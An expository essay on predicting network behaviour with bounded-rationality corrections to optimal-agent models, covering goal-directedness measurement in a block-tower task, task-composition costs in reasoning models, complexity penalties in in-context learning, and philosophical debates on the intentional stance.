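goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (ability-limited return − random return),

where each return is an average over many runs.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, whose heights are random between 5 and 10 cm. Choosing two blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and always choosing the two tallest gives 17 cm. Suppose also that the model averages 16.2 cm, and that an agent that makes the model's usual measuring errors but no others averages 16.8 cm. The model's goal-directedness is its gain over random choice divided by that agent's gain, which is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. The optimal-agent prediction of 17 cm is 0.8 cm too high. Measuring errors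 account for 0.2 cm of this, and the other 0.6 cm needs another explanation.

A score of 0 means the model does no better than random choice, and a negative score means it does worse. A score of 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow, which may still be far from perfect. In the example, a model that averaged 16.8 cm would score 1, and one that averaged 17 cm would score 1.11. Unless it is due to chance, a score above 1 means the predictor has underestimated the model's abilities.

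The score becomes unreliable when the ability-limited agent barely beats random choice, because the denominator is then close to zero. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. They use such cases to show that a measure must distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. They think Everitt and colleagues' approach could in theory do so, but the formula gives 0/0 for the stone.

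### The block-tower experiment

The models worked in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks. They chose one action at a time and could reason in writing before each. Measuring a block returned its true height plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. According to the prompt, the readings were noisy, repeating them would help, and there was no limit on how many the models could take.

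Averaging *n* readings divides the typical error by √*n*. If two blocks are 8 and 8.5 cm high, a model that takes one reading of each will judge the shorter one to be taller 33% of the time. With five readings of each, the rate of mistakes falls to 17%, and with twenty it falls to 3%.

To measure this ability, the researchers asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its error. They then simulated an agent with the same errors building the two-block tower. For each simulated run, they took the true heights from one of the model's real runs and added to each an error drawn at random from those recorded for that model. The agent then chose the two blocks with the largest estimates. Suppose the true heights are 9, 8 and 7.5 cm and the errors are −0.2, −0.4 and +0.3 cm. The agent estimates 8.8, 7.6 and 7.8 cm, so it chooses the first and third blocks and builds a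 tower of 16.5 cm instead of 17 cm. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations for each setting and compared them with 30 real runs of the model.

In a second task, the model was given the heights and had to divide all the blocks into two towers, making the lower one as high as possible. Separate tests measured how many divisions the model could list, how accurately it calculated the resulting tower heights, and whether it could pick the best division from a complete list. Five blocks allow 15 divisions. If a model can list only ten, the simulated agent considers ten at random and misses the best one a third of the time.

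The third task also required the model to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The fourth task combined all of this with measuring. Unlike the formula *p*^*t*, the simulation accounts for how much each error affects the tower, since confusing two blocks of almost the same height makes little difference.

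### Why models fell short of their own abilities

Most of the models, all from early 2025 or earlier, did worse than their measured abilities allowed. None clearly reached a score of 1 on either task that involved measuring, although chance could explain the shortfalls of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models often fell short because they took too few measurements. Every model took significantly fewer per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task.

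In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once. Three of the readings were above 10 cm, the maximum block height, though the prompt did not mention this limit. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but it built a suboptimal pair of towers without doing so.

Taking fewer readings is sometimes reasonable. In a run with four blocks, the same model measured the two leading blocks four times each and the others once each, and built the tallest possible tower. A model that only has to find the tallest blocks can measure the short ones less often. But most models did not build the best towers, so this does not fully justify their taking fewer readings.

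Weaknesses in the measured abilities can't explain the remaining gap, because the simulated agent has the same weaknesses. If the model usually misjudges a height by 0.4 cm, so does the simulated agent. The model must therefore have used its abilities less well in the whole task than in the separate tests, unless the simulation combines them wrongly.

Everitt and colleagues interpret this as a lack of willingness. They also tested whether long conversations could explain the result instead. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, which became at least as long as the one for the whole task. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception. In the logs, the models also nearly always identified measuring the blocks as the first step.

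Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" made its towers somewhat better, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than the ability-limited agent. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in five older models, where discouraging prompts reliably reduced effort and quality but encouraging ones had mixed effects. Effort therefore depends on the prompt, but this doesn't explain why effort drops when a task becomes part of a larger one.

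The models may also have had goals besides the one in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained them to answer briefly and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A model that weighs accuracy against speed could be pursuing that mixture of goals well, and the predictor would then have assumed the wrong goal. A dislike of repetitive work would have a similar effect, since measuring five blocks is more tedious than measuring one. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that more capable models avoid certain tedious tasks when given a choice.

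### The cost of combining tasks in newer reasoning models

Combining abilities may itself lower a model's performance, even if the model is fully directed at the task. Everitt and colleagues could not test models trained to reason at length, because these models often made up the environment's replies, so the evidence on newer models comes from other tasks.

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several of them in one prompt. If the model answered each question as well in a batch as alone, the share of correct answers would stay the same, though independent errors would still make it less likely that every answer in a batch was correct. On a set of difficult science questions, the share fell for every model. For Claude Opus 5, it fell by about seven percentage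 points in batches of ten.

The models also reasoned less about each question. In the open-weight models, the reasoning per question shrank roughly as

tokens in a batch of *k* / tokens alone = *k*^*m*,

with a median *m* of −0.54. A question in a batch of ten therefore got about 29% of the reasoning it got alone. Long and short questions shrank by about the same factor, but accuracy fell mostly on those that needed long reasoning. Li and colleagues infer that short questions normally get more reasoning than they need and can afford to lose some.

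To test whether less reasoning could cause the errors, the researchers gave models one question at a time and cut off the reasoning at about the length it reached when the models answered questions in a batch. Accuracy fell in the same pattern as in batches but by more, perhaps because the cut was abrupt. The researchers do not know why models shorten their reasoning in batches.

Even two problems in one prompt can be enough. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, either one or two per prompt.

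| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy in pairs | Reasoning tokens per problem alone | Reasoning tokens per problem in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 62.4% | 28,771 | 20,165 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 52.8% | 9,240 | 5,635 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 17,408 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 67.0% | 23,090 | 13,653 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 65.0% | 29,615 | 19,630 |

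Models also reasoned less when irrelevant text preceded a single problem, mainly because they checked their answers less. On easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after 12% fewer tokens, but its reasoning after that point was 36% shorter. A prompt asking for maximum effort made GPT-OSS-120B reason slightly longer, but irrelevant text still cut its reasoning by 51%, the same proportion as without the prompt.

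Too little effort probably explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model to keep its reasoning at nearly full length after irrelevant text, and its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%. Conversely, when Gemini 3 Flash answered science questions later in a conversation, its reasoning was 74% shorter but its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

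The order of the tasks doesn't explain the block-tower results well. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) found that models sharing a token budget between exam questions spend less on later ones and respond little to how many points each question is worth. A model that did this with blocks would measure carefully and then build carelessly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead tended to fall slightly short on measuring and build about as well as they did in the separate test.

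Studies differ on how much reasoning reduces the gap between solving steps separately and solving them combined. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), GPT-4o failed 49% of the combined problems whose steps it could solve separately, while the reasoning model o4-mini failed only 18%. But *AgentCoMa* (2025), which combines a commonsense step with an arithmetic step, found an average gap of 29%, as large for reasoning models as for others. Some of these gaps may also come from faulty grading. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) first found a gap in 33 to 48% of its families of mathematics problems, depending on the model, but in only 24 to 37% after removing suspected grading errors.

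### When the parts do not predict the whole

The method works only if a task divides into parts whose errors combine in a predictable way. A commenter in the online discussion *GDM paper* (GDM is Google DeepMind) raises this objection. For example, *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) describes robot skills that worked well when each started from a good position but stalled when run in sequence, because each had to start from wherever the last one had left the gripper and the objects. A simulation based on the skills' separate success rates would have overestimated how well the sequence worked.

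The simulation can also underestimate how well a model will perform. Suppose a model overestimates every block by 0.5 cm in half its runs and underestimates every block by 0.5 cm in the rest. It always ranks the blocks correctly, but the simulated agent draws a separate error for each block and sometimes ranks them wrongly, so the model could score above 1. Li and colleagues found that most models answered simple factual and commonsense questions better in batches than one at a time, which is another way separate tests can underestimate a model.

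The separate tests may also understate what a model can do. In one published run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped after five readings of a block, although it could have taken a hundred, which would have reduced its typical error from 4.5% to 1% of the height. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. If a model also puts too little effort into the small tasks, its measured ability will be too low and its score too high.

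The commenter also objects that the benchmark is nearly saturated, since Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 score above 95% and even GPT-4 scores above 70%. These scores leave little room to detect whether later models use their abilities more fully. But a score near 100% is useful for prediction, because it means the ability-limited agent's performance was close to the model's.

Everitt and colleagues used a single environment and say that hundreds of tasks across tens of domains would be better. They also had to adjust their prompts, because some models treated their first division of the blocks as if it had to be the best. Models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, but several scored 1 on dividing the blocks and less on other tasks. A predictor therefore can't safely use a model's score on one task to scale down the prediction for another.

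The drop in performance from combining abilities also does not carry over reliably from one model to another. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could keep track of other people's false beliefs, first by asking them directly and then by giving them a task where they had to act. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act, which would turn a 90% success rate into about 55%. For GPT-5, the study did not confirm any difference.

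It is therefore safer to measure each ability in the specific model being predicted, while that model has other work to do. Li and colleagues found that a model lost accuracy on largely the same questions in batches of different sizes (a correlation of 0.81 after correcting for noise). Between different models, the correlation was only 0.24.

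## Correcting the model with a penalty on complex strategies

The corrections so far take a trained network and limit how well it pursues its goal. But training also determines which strategy a network uses, and sometimes the network learns one with a higher training loss than another it could have learnt. To predict this, one can add a penalty on complex strategies to the optimal-agent model and let the evidence from training gradually outweigh the penalty.

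Researchers have worked out this correction for in-context learning, in which a network learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a language model that sees a few labeled reviews can label the next one.

### Two ways to predict the next ball

The simplest task in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses several urns, each with its own mix of coloured balls. A program picks an urn at random and draws balls from it, putting each one back. The network receives the colours drawn so far, but not which urn they came from, and predicts the next colour.

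Wurgaft and colleagues compare the network with two versions of the Bayesian average described earlier. The memorising predictor averages the mixes of the training urns, weighted by how well each fits the balls so far. The generalising predictor knows only the distribution that the urns came from. If every mix is equally likely, it gives colour *k* the probability

(*n*ₖ + 1) / (*n* + *m*),

where *n* is the number of balls drawn, *n*ₖ is how many of them had colour *k*, and *m* is the number of colours.

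Suppose training used two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and the remaining balls in each were blue. After draws of red, red, blue, the first urn is four times as likely as the second (0.128 against 0.032), so the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on the next draw. The generalising predictor gives red a probability of 0.60.

The memorising predictor does better on average on the training urns, but it can't adapt to a new one. If a new urn has 60% red balls and 60 of the first 100 draws are red, the memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the first training urn, so it still gives red a probability of 0.8. The generalising predictor gives 61/102, or about 0.6.

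Because the training loss depends only on the training urns, an optimal-agent model based on that loss predicts the memorising strategy. If the network generalises instead, the model overpredicts the network's performance on the training urns and underpredicts it on new ones.

### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that whether a network generalises depends on how many tasks it trained on. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The prompt gave up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and an output equal to the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The network had to predict the output for new inputs. Here the memorising predictor averages over the weight lists used in training. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which estimates the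 weights from the examples and shrinks them towards zero.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely followed that of the memorising predictor. With more tasks, it moved towards that of ridge regression. Giving the network more training sequences per task generally made it more like the memorising predictor for up to 16,384 tasks, as expected. From 32,768 tasks, it made the network more like ridge regression, even though memorising would still have given a lower training loss. For a smaller network, the effect reversed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not change this.

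Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, because a Bayesian predictor whose prior contains only the training tasks would not behave this way. They also built a predictor that blurred each stored task by the amount that worked best on new tasks. The network still outperformed it, so imprecise memory of the training tasks does not explain the behaviour on its own.

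However, whether a strategy is Bayes-optimal depends on the choice of prior. Ridge regression is also Bayes-optimal for someone who knows the distribution the tasks came from but not the tasks themselves. We need to explain why training would lead a network to behave as if it had that prior.

### Weighing evidence against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues use rational analysis, a method from cognitive science. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a process in which a researcher specifies a learner's goal and environment, derives the best behaviour, tests it against data and revises the assumptions if necessary. Wurgaft and colleagues assume the network weighs the two strategies as a Bayesian would, but with two limits.

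The first is that the network learns inefficiently. As in the scaling law described earlier, part of the loss shrinks as a power of the amount of training, and equals A/N^α after N steps. From this they infer that N steps give the network as much evidence as γ · N^(1−α) steps would give an ideal learner. If α is 0.5, the network needs four times as much training to get twice the evidence.

The second is a preference for simple strategies. Before training, each strategy has a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that carries it out. The exponent β sets how strongly extra length lowers the probability, and is unrelated to the β of the Boltzmann model. The memorising program has to include a table of all the training urns, so it gets longer as their number grows, while the generalising program only has to count.

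Together these give the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising:

η = γ · N^(1−α) · (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalising and memorising predictors on the training tasks, so the first term is the evidence that memorising works better. The second term is the penalty for its extra complexity, and the factor ln 2 converts bits to natural logarithms. The network's predicted output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs:

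*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)),

prediction = *w* · (memorising prediction) + (1 − *w*) · (generalising prediction).

This is the information-cost model applied to strategies instead of actions. The preference for simple programs serves as the default policy, and the weight on performance grows as training continues.

The network switches from mostly generalising to mostly memorising when η is zero. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, γ is 1, and memorising lowers the loss by 0.05. The generalising program takes 10,000 bits and the memorising program 14,400. Their square roots are 100 and 120, so the penalty is 0.693 × 20, or 13.9. The evidence reaches 13.9 when √N is 277, after about 77,000 steps.

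| Training steps | Evidence | η | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 10.0 | −3.9 | 0.02 |
| 77,000 | 13.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90,000 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 0.76 |
| 160,000 | 20.0 | 6.1 | 0.998 |

If the two predictors gave red probabilities of 0.68 and 0.60, as in the earlier example, the network's predicted probability after 90,000 steps would be 0.66.

With more urns, the memorising program is longer and its advantage is usually smaller, because the training urns cover the possible mixes more densely. If the program takes 19,600 bits and lowers the loss by only 0.04, the network switches to memorising after about 480,000 steps. Someone who stopped training at 100,000 steps would see a network that memorised with fewer urns and one that generalised with more, and might conclude that the number of tasks had a fixed threshold. The formula also accounts for transient generalisation, seen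 in earlier experiments, in which a network handles new tasks well at first but loses the ability as training continues.

### How well the formula predicts

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urn, regression and classification tasks. In the classification task, a network can label a noisy item by recalling the item from training or by copying the label of a matching item in the prompt. For each combination of settings, such as prompt length and network width, they trained 11 networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. They fitted α, β and γ to the networks' outputs at 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and kept the rest for testing.

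The formula closely predicted the networks' outputs in both fitted and held-out cases, with three fitted parameters for each set of 11 training runs and no access to the weights. Over 72 such sets, mean R² was 0.97 in regression, mean agreement was 0.92 in classification, and mean rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. An earlier method, which fitted the mixture of strategies separately at every point, would have needed more than 900 parameters for many of these sets and could not have predicted the held-out points.

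The held-out cases came from the same grid of training times and task numbers as the fitted ones, so they mostly test whether the formula can interpolate. As a harder test, the researchers trained networks for longer, with 2 million steps on 256 urns and 10 million on 512. The time to the switch grew faster than the number of urns, as the formula predicts, but the last two networks switched later than it predicted.

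Those runs also used a learning rate that decreased over time. At a constant rate, networks often stopped moving towards the memorising predictor before they reached it, which the formula doesn't predict. Even the decreasing rate was unreliable in regression, where it worked after an initial 500-step increase but much less well after a 5,000-step one.

Wider networks memorised more tasks, and the fitted penalty β fell exponentially with the width of their feedforward blocks (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately). In the worked example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would bring the switch forward from 77,000 steps to about 7,500. Raventós and colleagues had similarly found that making their smaller network wider or deeper raised its task-diversity threshold. A shortage of capacity can therefore improve performance on new tasks, and a β fitted to a small network can't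 be reused for a larger one. Extrapolating β to a width that nobody has fitted would test the theory better than refitting it each time.

### Where the correction depends on choices made by hand

The length of the shortest program is impossible to compute in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing each predictor's code together with any stored data. They used four standard file compressors and took the smallest result. The compressed size shows how compactly a computer can store a strategy, but some short programs may be harder for a transformer to learn than some long ones.

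This caused a visible failure in three of the classification conditions. The networks memorised when there were few items, but the two compressed files were about the same size, so the formula predicted too little memorisation. The researchers then multiplied the size of the generalising program by five in those conditions only, and the formula fitted well. The factor of five is in effect a fourth parameter, which they chose after seeing the result.

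The derivation of the evidence term is also not rigorous. It defines γ as a constant divided by a strategy's loss, and the two strategies have different losses. If each strategy had its own γ, the losses would cancel and training would provide no evidence for either. Wurgaft and colleagues use the same γ for both, so the main support for the formula is its fit to the data rather than its derivation.

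The formula's predictions also depend on which strategies it includes. The task alone determines both ideal predictors, but Wurgaft and colleagues limited the formula to these two because they had seen networks behave like them. Networks behave like neither early in training, and the researchers excluded this phase using a cutoff chosen by rule of thumb. Someone facing an unfamiliar task would not know which strategies to include, and a free choice raises the general worry that a rational model can fit anything.

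The networks were also very small, with internal vectors of 64 numbers. The researchers fitted and tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks, and have not yet used it to predict outputs on new tasks, where the two strategies differ most.

### Simplicity within the prompt

A network may also favour simple explanations while it reads a prompt, even without a separate penalty on complexity. Suppose a coin is either fair or has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The second hypothesis includes the first as a special case, but it spreads its probability over many kinds of sequence. A particular sequence with five heads in ten tosses has a probability of 0.00036 under the unknown bias and 0.00098 under the fair coin. With eight heads, the unknown bias gives the higher probability, 0.0020 compared with 0.00098. A Bayesian who starts by considering the two hypotheses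 equally likely therefore favours the simple one until the data contradict it.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) found this behaviour in transformers trained on two kinds of sequence, one where the next symbol depended only on the current symbol and one where it depended on the last three. The more complex rule can reproduce any sequence of the simpler kind, but the networks used the simpler rule when it was sufficient. GPT-4 also used the simpler rule when the examples in its prompt fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits".

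These results support treating in-context learning as Bayesian prediction, but they don't test the penalty in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, because that penalty concerns what a network learns in training. An extension to language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters also supports the Bayesian view without testing the penalty. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula to predict how answers change as the number of examples in the prompt grows, and reports a correlation of 0.98 on held-out cases.

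### Does a network always memorise in the end?

In Wurgaft and colleagues' regression runs, networks above the task-diversity threshold approached both the memorising and the generalising predictor at once, but approached the memorising one faster. They therefore dispute the claim that such networks only become more like the generalising predictor. They expect these networks to memorise eventually, though it might take extremely long. According to the formula, the networks must do so whenever memorising gives even slightly lower loss.

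In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence of two thresholds instead of one. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which the next state depends on the current one. Each sequence came from one of a fixed number of sources. A network can memorise or generalise using either the frequencies of single states or those of neighbouring pairs, which gives four candidate strategies.

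With fewer than about 94 sources, the networks memorised without first learning the best generalising strategy. Above that number, they generalised first and memorised later. The delay grew steeply with the number of sources, and extrapolation suggests that it becomes infinite at about 7,000. A second estimate, based on the share of sources that the networks memorised, put this upper threshold at about 5,000. The formula has no such threshold. Gibson and colleagues attribute it mainly to the limited ability of the network's later layers to turn a compact label for a source into the right predictions. If they are right, a network that generalises between the two thresholds has not trained long enough to memorise, while one that generalises above the upper threshold lacks the capacity to do so.

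The lower threshold seems to depend on which strategy the network learns faster. When the researchers made the network learn the generalising circuit more slowly, without changing the architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. The slowdown changed neither the strategies' losses nor the lengths of their programs, so the formula could reproduce the shift only with refitted parameters. The researchers also trained 64 networks on 94 sources, changing only the random starting point. Some soon generalised, while others still hadn't after 50,000 steps. The formula gives a single weight for each combination of training time and number of tasks, so it can't predict this split.

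Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether generalising and memorising are separate strategies. On their account, a model generalises when it has only partly learned to memorise. They studied the regression task with kernel regression, a simpler learner that combines fixed features of the prompt and can't develop new internal circuits. As it gets more data, it first learns the average of the training tasks, then terms that multiply up to three numbers from the prompt, then more complicated terms. After the second stage, its predictions are close to ridge regression. The later terms pull its predictions towards the nearest training task, so its error on new tasks falls and then rises.

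The later terms depend on details of the training tasks beyond their average and spread. When Turnbull and Simon removed some of these details while keeping the number of tasks the same, transformers took much longer to memorise. They conclude that this time depends on how closely the training tasks resemble a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, not on how many there are. A table of the altered tasks should compress to about the same size as before, so Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could explain the delay only if the change also made memorising less advantageous. Someone who knows only the number of training tasks may therefore badly misjudge when a network will start to memorise.

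## When a corrected model becomes a description of mechanism

Suppose a network answers twenty yes-or-no questions and gets seven wrong. A predictor could explain the errors by assuming the network has seven limits, one for each question it missed. The corrected model would fit all twenty answers but would not help predict the twenty-first, because it would only be a record of the first twenty.

Real corrections are less crude, but each adds something the predictor can adjust, and with enough adjustments a model that assumes a goal will fit any behaviour. More detailed limits may also start to describe particular operations inside the network. The model may then predict well, but its predictions come entirely from the description of the mechanism and not from the assumed goal.

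*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that for every deterministic system, some combination of a goal and beliefs about its surroundings makes its actual behaviour the only optimal one. A perfect fit therefore shows little about the system. The framework allows a predictor to ascribe any goal and any beliefs, and one ascription that always works is the belief that any departure from the system's actual behaviour will destroy all chance of success. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone would learn much from ascribing this belief, and suspect that bounded rationality may help to separate useful ascriptions from empty ones.

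Attributing limits to a network can explain as little as attributing goals to it. McGregor and colleagues treat a limit as a restriction on which behaviours are possible, and ask whether the system's behaviour performs at least as well as any other the limit allows. If a predictor adds limits until only the network's actual behaviour is possible, the network is optimal for any goal.

But a limit can also lead to a definite prediction that nobody would have made without it. McGregor and colleagues discuss a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. In a simple form, the driver has to take the second of two identical exits to get home, but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. Turning off at random half the time at each exit gets him home on one trip in four, which is the best he can do.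 We can therefore predict random behaviour from the goal and the memory limit alone, though it would make no sense for a driver with a normal memory.

### Dennett, Stich and Cherniak on imperfect rationality

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much irrationality the intentional stance can accommodate. Dennett started by assuming full rationality because he thought we can't predict anything from ascribed beliefs without it. If a mouse sees a cat on the left and cheese on the right, we expect it to go right only because we assume it will act sensibly on what it sees. When such a prediction fails, Dennett says, people first revise the information or goals they ascribed, and question the system's rationality only later. If a person remains unpredictable, others may give up the intentional stance and rely on observed patterns of response, which he counts as a kind of design stance.

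Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, replied that people often do the opposite. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little change, Stich does not conclude that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. He assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums. Similarly, when a network gets long products wrong, the sensible first guess is that it is not yet good at multiplication. Dennett's order works better for the language model that fetched a useless key, because it had just solved a harder version of the same maze.

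Stich also objected to the argument that natural selection makes creatures rational. An animal that falls ill after one meal may avoid every food that looks similar. Most of its beliefs about those foods will be false, but selection can still favour this caution, because missing a meal does less harm than eating poison. Training likewise reinforces whatever lowers the loss on the training examples, and a collection of rough heuristics can do that without any sound procedure.

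Dennett could accept such failings by defining what Stich calls imperfect intentional systems, which have specified deficits in memory or reasoning. Researchers would test which one best predicts a given creature. The bounded-rationality corrections for networks are models of this kind. Dennett was uneasy about the idea. In a passage that Stich quotes, he compared it to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with up to *k* illegal moves counts as legal, and he saw no principled way to choose *k*. He later accepted that people use what they have learnt about one another's failings, but insisted that this knowledge rests on a framework of rational norms.

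The objection is strong when the predictor picks *k* to match the errors, but much weaker when *k* comes from elsewhere, such as a separate test of how many steps a network can trace.

Stich preferred to drop the ideal altogether. He argued that we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves, so we easily allow for mistakes we might make and are baffled by ones we can't imagine making. This may be right about people, but it is a poor way to predict networks. A language model that can write a working program may miscount thirty letters, and someone who judged it by their own abilities could get both predictions wrong. The optimum at least gives us a fixed standard for measuring unfamiliar errors.

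In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) looked for a standard between perfect rationality and none. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains, and knows that they live below the dam. If belief required no rationality, they might never conclude that they should leave, and we could predict nothing from what they believe. But no finite creature can do everything that seems appropriate given its beliefs and desires, even with a galaxy's resources and all the time left in the universe. Since people do predict each other successfully, Cherniak argues that they must require something in between. An agent has to attempt "some, but not necessarily all" of the actions that seem appropriate. It also has to avoid enough of the inappropriate ones, because otherwise a creature that acted at random would eventually qualify.

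Cherniak's condition requires an agent to take only some of the appropriate actions, so adding a limit to the model does not by itself mean abandoning the intentional stance. But a predictor needs to know which appropriate actions the network will miss, and the condition doesn't specify them. Search budgets, default policies and similar corrections are attempts to specify them, and to do so the predictor may have to start describing the mechanism.

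### What an overloaded bridge reveals

Herbert Simon remarked that a bridge in ordinary use is simply a level surface, and that its materials show when the load is too heavy. This suggests that a network's mechanism also has to show eventually. We learn little beyond the task from a network that performs optimally, but we can learn something about how it works when it fails.

Dennett made a similar concession. In an example that Stich describes, Dennett imagined two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's, while Sally runs a different program that produces the same actions. Ascribing Mary's beliefs and desires predicts the actions of all three equally well, but Sally's delays and errors may differ from Mary's. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, who defend rational models, also note in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and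 What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (2012) that one might expect a correct account of a mechanism to fit better than a correct account of its function, because the functional account can't capture deviations that the mechanism causes.

This is a serious problem for anyone correcting an optimal-agent model, because the corrections apply where the network, like an overloaded bridge, begins to fail. But an engineer can measure the load at which a bridge fails without knowing much about steel. The materials matter more for whether it sags slowly or snaps. Something similar seems to hold for networks. A single number can often summarise the length or depth at which a network begins to fail, but we would need to know how the network works to explain why Gemini 3.7 Flash, past its counting limit, so often gave a number exactly 100 too low.

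### The charge that rational models fit anything

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about models that treat people as near-optimal statisticians. Bowers and Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that researchers can change the assumed starting beliefs, quality of evidence or goal until almost any behaviour counts as optimal.

One of their examples is that people underestimate the speed of moving objects when contrast is low. A model explained this by assuming that people expect most things to move slowly and rely on that expectation more when they can't see well. The modellers said they had no direct evidence that the expectation was correct. Other researchers then found that people often overestimate fast speeds at low contrast. Two modellers replied that the theory could fit this too if the assumed expectation gave more weight to high speeds.

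Researchers can change the assumed goal just as easily. Football goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet they nearly always jump early. Some researchers proposed that goalkeepers are maximising something else, which includes how bad they feel after conceding a goal without jumping. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable but point out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too.

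Griffiths and colleagues replied that the charge confuses a framework with a model. Nobody can refute the general idea of explaining behaviour by optimal solutions, or by networks of simple units, but a specific model makes predictions that can be refuted. Researchers can also measure some of the assumptions separately, as one study of everyday predictions did by estimating the starting beliefs from data. Other kinds of model have just as many adjustable parts, which are often harder to see.

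Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, agreed that every approach has free parameters. But they complained that researchers rarely compare rational models with serious rivals, so different assumptions, or a model that doesn't assume optimality, might do equally well. By this stage, both sides wanted specific models that make new predictions, and they disagreed mainly about how many existing models had done so. Crupi and Calzavarini (2023) still see the reliance on rational analysis as central to what has gone wrong in one strand of the field.

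Bounded rationality offers another reply, although it also gives the modeller more to adjust. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, observes that rational analysis, as the psychologist John Anderson first described it, gave no general guidance for cases where actual behaviour differed from optimal behaviour. In boundedly rational analysis, researchers look for a resource limit that would cause the mismatch, add it to the model, work out the optimal behaviour again and look for the next mismatch. Each round tests the model again, and Fleig-Goldstein compares this to how research on gravity advanced by explaining departures from predicted orbits.

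A limit added to an optimal-agent model to correct its predictions is little evidence of a network's mechanism until someone finds that limit by another method. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, astronomers inferred another planet and then found Neptune with a telescope. They explained Mercury's departures from its predicted orbit the same way, but the planet they inferred, Vulcan, does not exist, and the theory of gravity had to change instead.

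Accounting for an agent's limits can also show that an apparent failing is rational. People often choose each answer about as often as it is likely to be right, instead of always choosing the most likely one. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, notes that this can't be justified for a reasoner with no limits but can be rational for one with limited memory. He argues that such results may justify a pattern of behaviour while leaving open how people came to have it. He also points out that approximating the ideal answer can take too much computation, and that a simple heuristic sometimes does better with the same resources. Someone predicting a limited network's behaviour therefore can't assume that the network approximates the ideal calculation.

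*Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018) proposes starting from an independently justified standard of rationality for limited agents, and then asking when agents who follow Bayes' rule would meet it. This constrains what counts as rational, but we still need evidence to determine how limited the agents are.

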